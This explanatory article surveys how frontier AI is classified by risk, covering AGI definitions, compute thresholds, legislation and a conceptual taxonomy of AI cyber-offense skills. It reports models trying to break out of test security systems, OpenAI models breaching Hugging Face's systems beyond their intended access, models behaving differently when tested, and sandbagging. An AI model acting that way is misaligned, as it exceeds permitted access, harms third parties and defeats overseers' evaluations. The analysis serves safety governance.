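# Classifying frontier AI by risk: cyber operations, state-sensitive uses and AI research

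## What a risk classification of frontier AI is for

A risk classification of frontier AI sorts the most capable AI models by the severe harm they could do or help someone do. Developers and governments use these classes to decide who may have a model, how closely its owner must guard it and whether work on it may continue. The practice is young and mostly voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a document on how they would manage risk as their models improved, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

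A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write text and computer code, answer questions in chemistry or law, and operate a computer. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, from which it learns patterns, and then refine it with further training, rather than programming each skill separately.

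A risk classification has to assess each area of a model's capability separately, because a single danger score for the whole model would give a decision-maker very little information. One model can pose several dangers at once. A model that knows enough about software to repair a program can also look for ways to break into it. The same model may know enough biology to help a student with an experiment or a terrorist with a weapon, and it may write code that its developer uses to train the next model. An expert on one of these dangers may know nothing about the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest. The skills also develop unevenly. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged", since leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones.

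The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed cut-off for model size or training compute, and the boundary shifts with a model's tools, permissions and surroundings. Fixed thresholds can quickly go out of date. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives the example of American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. Officials first set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second, but chips improved so fast that they had to update it six times within a decade, while the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries. The review also separates definitions that help people build AI from those that help people study its effects or regulate it. A risk class is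 mainly a tool for regulating, which here includes a company's rules for itself, and a good one picks out the systems that call for action.

### Basic terms

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to, whether or not it tends to. A model that can write a working attack on a web browser has that capability even if it refuses every such request. Propensity is what a system tends to do without being told to, such as bypassing a security restriction that keeps it from finishing its task.

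Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Astra, was much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws and building attacks on them. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where, instead of solving the problem, they could try to break into the surrounding security systems. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra is therefore more dangerous in capability but, on this test, safer in propensity. These figures are OpenAI's own. Bengio and colleagues also point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. This makes a clean record on propensity weaker evidence than it looks.

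A threat model describes how an actor and a system could bring about a particular harm. For example, a gang with no expert programmers might use a model to write ransomware that locks a hospital's records. Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a task with the system than without it. If beginners with only a search engine finish two steps of a ten-step laboratory procedure, and similar beginners with the model finish six, the uplift is four steps. Autonomy is how much of the task the system completes without human help. A model that breaks into a practice network after one instruction has more autonomy than a model whose operator must choose every move. Uplift matters most when the main obstacle is the attacker's lack of skill. A system that can act without human help can also cause harm on its own, so autonomy matters even when there is no attacker.

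A safeguard is a measure that limits misuse or theft of a model, or unintended actions by it, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. A capability threshold is the point on a capability scale at which a scheme requires some action. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one threshold is the ability to give a beginner meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Levels are the ordered classes that thresholds define, and OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical.

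OpenAI's thresholds measure capability, so a better filter can make a model fit for release but does not lower its level. "Critical" therefore does not mean "too dangerous to release". Astra is at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it after judging its safeguards sufficient.

### Uses of a class

Risk classes take effect through what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which specify what a developer must do once a stated condition holds. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two main commitments of this kind. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

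In Astra's case, a suspected risk class was enough to put the commitments into effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so securing them becomes more urgent as capability rises.

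Training also slowed, but only partly because of the risk class. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident and held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

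By 1 September OpenAI had decided to classify Astra at the Critical level. When it released the model two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed the safeguards it had added for Astra and similar models, including encryption of saved copies and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. Restrictions of this kind also hinder network defenders, who need much the same functions as attackers, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

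A developer can also use a risk class to decide when to involve a government. In the August announcement, OpenAI committed to having government agencies test Astra. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for consulting the US government on nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. The United States also has its own designation, "covered frontier model", under Executive Order 14409.

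### Model, harness, use and user

People who disagree about a model's class are often classifying different things. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model called Heron, and a scheme rates cyber risk from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

Testers begin with Heron alone, typing questions and reading the answers. The answers explain known software flaws and include fragments of attack code. A skilled person would still have to assemble and correct the fragments, so the testers put Heron at level 1.

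Next they connect the same weights to a harness, which is the software, tools and memory through which a model acts. Heron now has a command line, a file of notes that lasts from one session to the next, and unlimited attempts. It breaks into a practice network without human help, so they classify the model with its harness at level 3.

A regulator who classifies uses puts Heron at level 1 when it drafts letters for a bank and at level 3 when it adjusts the valves at a waterworks, even though nobody there wants it to attack anything. Finally, an official who classifies users or owners puts Heron at level 2 when a vetted firm uses it to test its clients' networks, and at level 3 when the customer is anonymous. If a hostile intelligence service steals the weights, the change of owner changes Heron's class, even though the weights stay the same.

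All four choices appear in practice. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. OpenAI says Astra meets the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access", so its statement describes a model in a harness. In the European Union's AI Act, the "high-risk" category depends largely on what a system is for, while the rules on "systemic risk" concern the capabilities of general-purpose models. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, depends on the user. OpenAI opened it only to selected customers of a programme for authorised security work, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026.

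What a classification should rate depends on the decision it informs. If the decision is how well to guard a model's weights, the classification should assume the best harness a thief could build, because a thief would not be limited to the developer's product. Rating the bare model would understate the risk. If the decision is whether a waterworks may install Heron, the use and the permissions the operator grants matter more. A class based on use doesn't help a developer whose model is still in training, because the model has no users yet.

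### Taxonomy and scale

OpenAI's 2025 framework combines a taxonomy, which lists kinds of capability, with a scale for how much of each kind a model has. The taxonomy has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The scale has the two levels already named, so there are six combinations of category and level, each with its own threshold.

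To enter the taxonomy, a capability must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy once it had begun.

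A capability that doesn't meet one of these criteria may still go on a second list for further study, with no levels defined for it. That list includes nuclear and radiological capability, as well as sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real conditions.

A capability level does not mean the same thing in every category. High capability in biology calls for protection against both theft and misuse, while High capability in self-improvement calls only for security controls. Levels therefore cannot be added across categories.

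Other taxonomies sort harms instead of capabilities. Bengio and colleagues group them under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The World Internet Conference uses five groups and leaves out military applications, which removes many of the uses that states care about most. This omission is harder to correct than a badly placed threshold, because testers who use a threshold will eventually see that it is in the wrong place, but they have no reason to measure a capability that is missing from the list.

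### Who classifies

Developers do most of the classifying. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. This means the company that wants to sell a model also decides whether it is safe to sell. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate such decisions before release. A developer can also change its own scheme. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was under revision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each step from research to internal use to public release, and confirmed that the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

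State institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models with their own staff. Legislators decide which risk categories the law requires developers to address. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's risk categories reflect that purpose, so it lists cybersecurity as "cyber offense", one of several systemic risks.

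Independent researchers mostly supply or check the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. This lets outsiders see the evidence behind a safety decision but does not give them a vote on it.

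### The order of the work

Someone who has to make or judge a classification faces these questions, each of which depends on the answers before it:

1. Is a broad label such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, enough for the decision, or does the decision need a profile of separate capabilities?
2. What can the system do in cyber operations, and with how much human help?
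3. Which of its possible uses do states treat as sensitive, and on what grounds?
4. How much AI research can it do, and could it speed up the development of its own successors?
5. Where should the levels lie, and what evidence places a model in one of them?
6. How does the result compare with the class that another scheme would give the same model?
7. How well does the evidence support the classification, and the claim that classifying models reduces harm?

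## Deciding whether a broad label such as AGI is enough

A broad label describes a whole model with a single term or number. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rule-makers like such labels because one threshold is easier to explain and enforce than a table of separate capabilities. A broad label can work as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. But developers can't use it to decide which safeguards a model needs, because two models with the same label can pose quite different dangers.

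### The main broad schemes

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. Define AGI by what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. A system needs no consciousness or humanlike understanding to qualify.
2. Count both generality, meaning the range of tasks, and performance, meaning how well the system does them.
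3. Require cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional.
4. Judge potential. A system that can do a job qualifies even if no employer ever uses it.
5. Test on tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to score automatically.
6. Mark out stages along the way instead of a single finishing line.

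Their grid sets performance against generality. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Human workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
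| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is assigned a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging because it wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. They called their ratings approximate because there was no standard set of tasks for determining them.

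An AGI level is based on performance at most tasks, which makes it hard to use for assessing risk. A Competent AGI may be Superhuman at a few tasks, and its level doesn't show whether breaking into computer networks is one of them. Morris and colleagues recommended that a model's documentation list the mix of levels it reaches across tasks. They also warned that the order in which a system gains skills may matter for safety, for example if it masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

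Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, and each contributes up to 10% of an overall score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a model could in principle reach 90% overall while still scoring zero on that ability.

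The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine separate five-level scales, with human-equivalent ability at the top, and do not combine the ratings into a total. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, vision and other human abilities, but none measures hacking or weapons design, so the resulting profile is the wrong one for a risk decision. The scale called "manipulation" is about handling objects, not deceiving people.

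The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, goes furthest towards a single number. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, even when no two models have taken the same set. The method assumes that each model has one capability value C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, related by this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

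A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 30 points above should score about 95%. Epoch's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150 by convention. The index is useful for tracking progress over several years, as older benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models, but it has no separate value for any particular danger.

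### Definitions that come apart

These schemes differ on where AGI begins, and the differences have become more serious as models have improved. In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, attributed this to AI's jagged progress, which means a system can satisfy one definition years before another. If AI had progressed smoothly, for example from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

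When researchers began to use the term AGI widely in the early 2000s, it usefully separated a distant goal from the narrow programs of the day, which recognised postcodes or filtered spam. Toner compares AGI to a cloud that looks like a single point from far away, and places current systems inside it. Serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still expected it to take a decade or more. Toner writes that in the same conversation, one speaker may mean OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

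The grid in *Levels of AGI* shows how far apart definitions of AGI are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because of their generality, and Morris and colleagues place that definition at Emerging. Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent. *Levels of AGI* matches the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to Exceptional. A contract or safety policy that uses the term AGI without defining it could take effect at any of these levels.

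Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters and why. Fully automated AI research could lead to very rapid progress, and an AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses. A self-sufficient AI could dispense with people because it would no longer need them for energy or chips. These predictions could be wrong or the milestones badly measured, but each milestone comes with a stated consequence that someone can prepare for.

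A drafter could answer part of this criticism by writing one definition into the document and using it consistently. Everyone would then know what the label meant, but they might still have no reason to act when a model met that definition.

### Whether reaching AGI calls for action

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made that objection in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2025, when the release of o3 had revived the argument over whether AGI had arrived. They argue that a company declaring it has built AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses, policymakers or safety staff.

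They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded because an explosion is easy to observe, and the bomb changed the war and world politics at once. With AGI, however, no particular test score marks a sudden change in what AI can do, and the effects would be slower because businesses need decades to adopt a general-purpose technology. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual economic growth averaged less than 3%.

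Narayanan and Kapoor find a fault in every way of defining the term:

- Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the world as much as the system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, and no laboratory test can settle that.
- Definitions based on internals, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, are hard to test.
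- Definitions based on behaviour usually come down to benchmarks, and developers can train a system to beat a benchmark without making it useful.

They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on the access people give it, for instance to the internet, a laboratory or a company's bank account. They think people can control AI at any level of capability by limiting its power, so they see no critical point at which control becomes impossible.

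The argument from slow adoption applies much better to economic effects than to cyber attacks. An attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise around AI, because one working copy of a capable model may be enough. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 also counts against their confidence about power, because OpenAI's models gained access that nobody had meant to give them.

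Neither weakness makes AGI a good trigger. The skill that mattered in July was breaking into networks, and a model can have that skill whether or not it matches humans at everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successors that are faster or better at improving AI. They point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after that.

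### What a general score can tell an evaluator

Broad measures are still somewhat useful despite these criticisms, because a larger or better-trained model usually improves at many things at once. The Epoch index depends on this, since one number per model would predict benchmark scores badly if skill at mathematics were unrelated to skill at programming. An attacker and a research engineer both benefit from a model that can read unfamiliar code, plan ahead and correct its own mistakes. A large jump in a general score is therefore a good reason to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities.

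A general measure can also draw attention to dangers that nobody has thought of and that evaluators therefore cannot test for. Morris and colleagues observe that people often associate AGI with "emergent" capabilities, which the developer did not anticipate. A chess engine is unlikely to develop such capabilities, but a system that can learn new tasks might acquire a dangerous skill after its last safety test. Its generality is therefore a reason to keep testing it after release.

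A general score stops being useful when it hides which risks a model poses. Suppose a scheme rates models from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on cyber operations, uses that states treat as sensitive, and AI research. In that order, a model called Kestrel scores (3, 2, 1) and another called Plover scores (1, 2, 3).

| | Kestrel (3, 2, 1) | Plover (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Main danger | A customer uses it to break into networks | The developer uses it to build stronger models faster than anyone can check them |
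| Where to act first | At the point of sale | Inside the company |
| Suitable safeguards | Filters on attack requests, identity checks for customers | Limits on internal use, human review of changes to training code |

Kestrel and Plover have the same average score but pose different risks. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Kestrel scores higher on cyber operations and Plover scores higher on AI research, so neither dominates. If the developer gave both models Plover's safeguards, customers could still use Kestrel for cyberattacks.

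Weighting the axes doesn't help much, because the ranking then depends on the scorer's priorities, which readers can't know from the totals alone. If w₁ is the weight on cyber operations and w₃ is the weight on AI research, Kestrel's total minus Plover's is 2(w₁ − w₃). Kestrel therefore ranks as riskier if the scorer gives cyber operations more weight than AI research, and Plover does if AI research gets more.

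Averaging often hides a high-risk capability on a scale of this size. Three axes with three levels each allow 27 profiles. Seven of them average exactly 2, and six of those contain a 3. A rule that required strict safeguards only when the average rose above 2 would miss nine profiles with a high-risk capability: those six and the three that combine one 3 with two 1s.

The average also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which an ordered scale doesn't guarantee. Kestrel and a model with the profile (2, 2, 2) both average 2. If the scheme's designers numbered the top level 10 instead of 3, Kestrel's average would rise to 4.3, while the other model's would stay at 2.

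Using the highest score works better than using the average. By that measure, Kestrel and Plover both score 3, which is enough to decide whether a board should review the release. The evaluators still need the profile to choose the safeguards.

A general score becomes less informative about any one danger as developers specialise their models. They give a model extra training in one field, as with GPT-6 Cyber, or try to remove dangerous knowledge in another. If capabilities always rose together, only the profiles (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3) would occur, and an average would lose no information.

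### Simple triggers in law

Legislators need a trigger that a company can check in advance and a court can apply, so a long profile of capabilities works poorly. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed two simpler triggers in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. The bill combines a permanent ban on a defined kind of system with a temporary pause on models above a certain amount of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train them. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place.

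Accounts of the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence define the term differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would include AGI as many people define it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the House version covers AI that surpasses people across most fields. The choice between "match" and "exceed" would decide whether a developer could lawfully build a human-level system. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

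All these accounts also include an alternative test, which covers systems able to bring about humanity's disempowerment. This test specifies a harm, so it is closer to a threat model than to a label. A system could meet it without matching people at most tasks. Testing for this ability safely would be very hard, but evaluators would at least know what to look for.

The Standard reports that the pause has a threshold of 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and it applies its systemic-risk rules to that model. The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets a threshold ten times higher, at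 10^26, according to a summary by Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation.

Engineers estimate the compute for a language model with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 150 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the threshold in the House bill and far below the one in S. 2938.

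The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A model also cannot distort the figure by underperforming in an evaluation. Compute is related to general capability, because more training usually produces a stronger model when the methods stay the same.

Methods improve, though. Suppose developers learn to reach a given capability with an eighth of the compute. A model that once needed 10^25 operations would then need 1.25 × 10^24, and the rule would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as capable. American officials had a similar problem with their controls on fast computers in the 1990s. The House bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year, but that official would have to decide whether to raise it to keep the rule focused on the few largest models or lower it to cover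 smaller models that have become dangerous.

Training compute also leaves out much of what happens after the main training. A better harness, more time to reason about each answer, or a short period of extra training on attack code can raise a model's capability with a small fraction of the original compute. Total compute also doesn't indicate what kind of danger a model poses, since Kestrel and Plover could have used the same number of operations. The European approach, in which crossing the threshold creates a presumption that either side can challenge, suits the evidence better than a fixed ban.

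Neither the House nor the Senate version of the Sanders and Casar bill has left committee. The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain under divided government. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that opens in January.

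*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific trigger under discussion. A revision of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. This is the kind of separate milestone that Toner recommends, and it would give auditors a particular activity to examine.

### GPT-6 Astra and the AGI claim

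OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That day the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small game-like environments. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context.

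The scores came out on the same day, so the 37-percentage-point gap comes from the harness, not progress over time. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web objected in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, rejected the label.

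Both scores are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. A buyer comparing two companies' models should use the standard harness, because otherwise the comparison mixes the quality of the models with the quality of the software around them. Someone who wants to know the most that Astra can do should use the higher score. The fourth principle in *Levels of AGI*, which concerns potential, also favours the higher score. Narayanan and Kapoor give an extreme example of the same problem, in which a language model that plays chess badly becomes superhuman at the game if it can download a chess engine.

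Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would settle whether Astra is AGI only under some definitions. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills outside its training data, and ARC-AGI-3 bears directly on that ability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and a set of unfamiliar games provides little evidence about that. To reach Competent AGI on the grid, Astra would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and these games sample only a few of them.

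The dispute over whether Astra is AGI makes little difference to a risk classification. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no level for AGI, and Astra's safeguards follow from its Critical level in cybersecurity. Removing its filters and checks on customers would be just as unsafe whether or not everyone agreed that it is AGI.

### Executive Order 14434 and "super intelligence"

Toner suggested the term "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because such AI was still distant enough for the term to point people in a general direction. A reader commented on her essay that misleading definitions of the term had already started to appear. In September 2026, the US government gave the term an official definition that covers even the simplest AI.

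The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had already pointed out that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing technical term. Researchers use that term for systems that far exceed people at nearly everything.

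The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence" but keeps the existing definition in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises this as a machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Spam filters and banks' programs for scoring loan applications fit that description. The federal label "super intelligence" therefore gives no information about how capable or dangerous a system is.

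The order has little legal effect for now. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that it changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and carries no penalties. Agencies don't have to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or presidential orders. The main risk is confusion. A federal report on "SI safety" may concern ordinary office software, while the bill by Sanders and Casar would ban "artificial superintelligence" outright. Anyone comparing such documents has to check each one's definition.

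A new definition could have more serious effects. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation that defines SI in line with the capabilities praised in the order. The proposal must address whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one for AI. If Congress replaced the old definition with one that covered only the most advanced systems, simpler programs could fall outside laws that now apply to them. A wider definition could bring new products under those laws. Arnold & Porter stress that only Congress can make this change.

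No proposed definition was public by the start of December. The adviser may have sent one to the president privately, because the order requires the adviser to send it but does not mention publication.

On the day the proposal was due, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make "super intelligence" a mandatory term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking process, with an analysis of costs and benefits, and could face a free-speech challenge. If the requirement took effect under the current definition, a company that sells spam filters and a company that trains frontier models would both have to use the term "super intelligence" to describe their products to investors.

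## Describing what a system can do in cyber operations

A cyber operation is an attempt to break into, spy on or disrupt other people's computers. Evaluators describe an AI system's cyber abilities in four main ways: its skills, the stages of an attack it can complete, how much it helps a person or does alone, and the strength of the defenses it can defeat. Each leaves gaps, so developers combine several in their official thresholds.

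### Skills

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* is a detailed list of hacking skills from a company that tests frontier models. A skill here means the ability to use knowledge to reach a goal, so a model doesn't show one by answering exam questions about network security. Version 1.1, from April 2025, has five main skills:

- Reconnaissance means collecting information about a target, from public sources or from inside its network.
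- Tool development means writing malware, which is harmful software, and other programs for an operation.
- Tool use means working with existing programs, including the ordinary ones already on the target's computers.
- Operational security means staying hidden during an operation and leaving little evidence afterwards.
- Gaining entry means finding and exploiting flaws in software, or deceiving people into giving access.

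Irregular separately lists domains, the settings in which a model uses its skills, such as mobile phones, industrial machinery and software supply chains. Reconnaissance before an attack is very different from reconnaissance inside a network, and a model may be good at only one. The taxonomy also includes "strengths", rare advantages such as the ability to break common encryption. An attacker with one of these could hit many more targets, or better protected ones.

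Scoring each skill separately can reveal a weakness that an overall score would hide. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85% for Sol, and 100% in simulated network attacks, against 94%. In evading detection, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. The average over the three skills rose from 77% to 84%, which conceals how little Astra improves on Sol in evading detection. Astra's perfect scores in the other two skills also mean that those challenges are now too easy to measure further progress.

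The taxonomy leaves out general programming, planning and coordinating several agents, because none of these is unique to hacking. Irregular argues that its tests cover some of them anyway. For example, a model that receives many network records has to write a program to sort them. But Irregular acknowledges that weak planning often holds AI systems back. A model could do well on every listed skill and still fail in a real operation because it didn't know what to do next.

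According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) believes that models increasingly gain attack capability as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. A developer therefore can't assume a model is safe just because nobody trained it to hack.

### Stages of an attack

Security specialists often describe an attack as a chain of steps in which the attacker studies the target, gets in, extends that access to more of the network and finally steals, alters or destroys something. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends mapping a model's abilities onto such a chain. It suggests using established catalogues, including the Cyber Kill Chain, which sets out the order of events, and MITRE ATT&CK,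 which lists attackers' methods.

The main use of the chain is to find bottlenecks, the stages where attackers usually get stuck. If success at each stage is independent of the others, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(attack) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has five stages, and a gang succeeds 90% of the time at four of them but only 10% of the time at the other. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. If a model made the gang perfect at one of its strong stages, this chance would barely change, but raising the weak stage from 10% to 50% would increase it to about 33%. A developer with limited time should therefore concentrate its safeguards on the stage where attackers most need help.

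The stages of a real attack are not independent, since an attacker who learns a lot early on will find the later stages easier. Evaluators also have to know the route in advance to define a chain, so the method works badly for a model that finds its own route. A test may also cover only part of the chain. AISI starts its simulated attacks at the point of initial network access, so a model can complete one without showing that it could have gained that access.

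### Uplift and autonomy

Evaluators measure uplift with controlled trials. They give the model to randomly chosen participants, have the others use a search engine or existing tools, and compare the results. To measure autonomy, they give the system a goal and record how far it gets without help.

A highly autonomous model gives the most uplift to the least skilled user. Suppose a beginner succeeds in 5% of attacks, an expert in 70% and a model working alone in 60%. The beginner gains 55 percentage points by handing the whole job to the model, while the expert gains nothing on any single attack. The expert can still gain from scale, because fifty copies of the model, each attacking a different target, would succeed about 30 times in the time the expert might need for one attack by hand.

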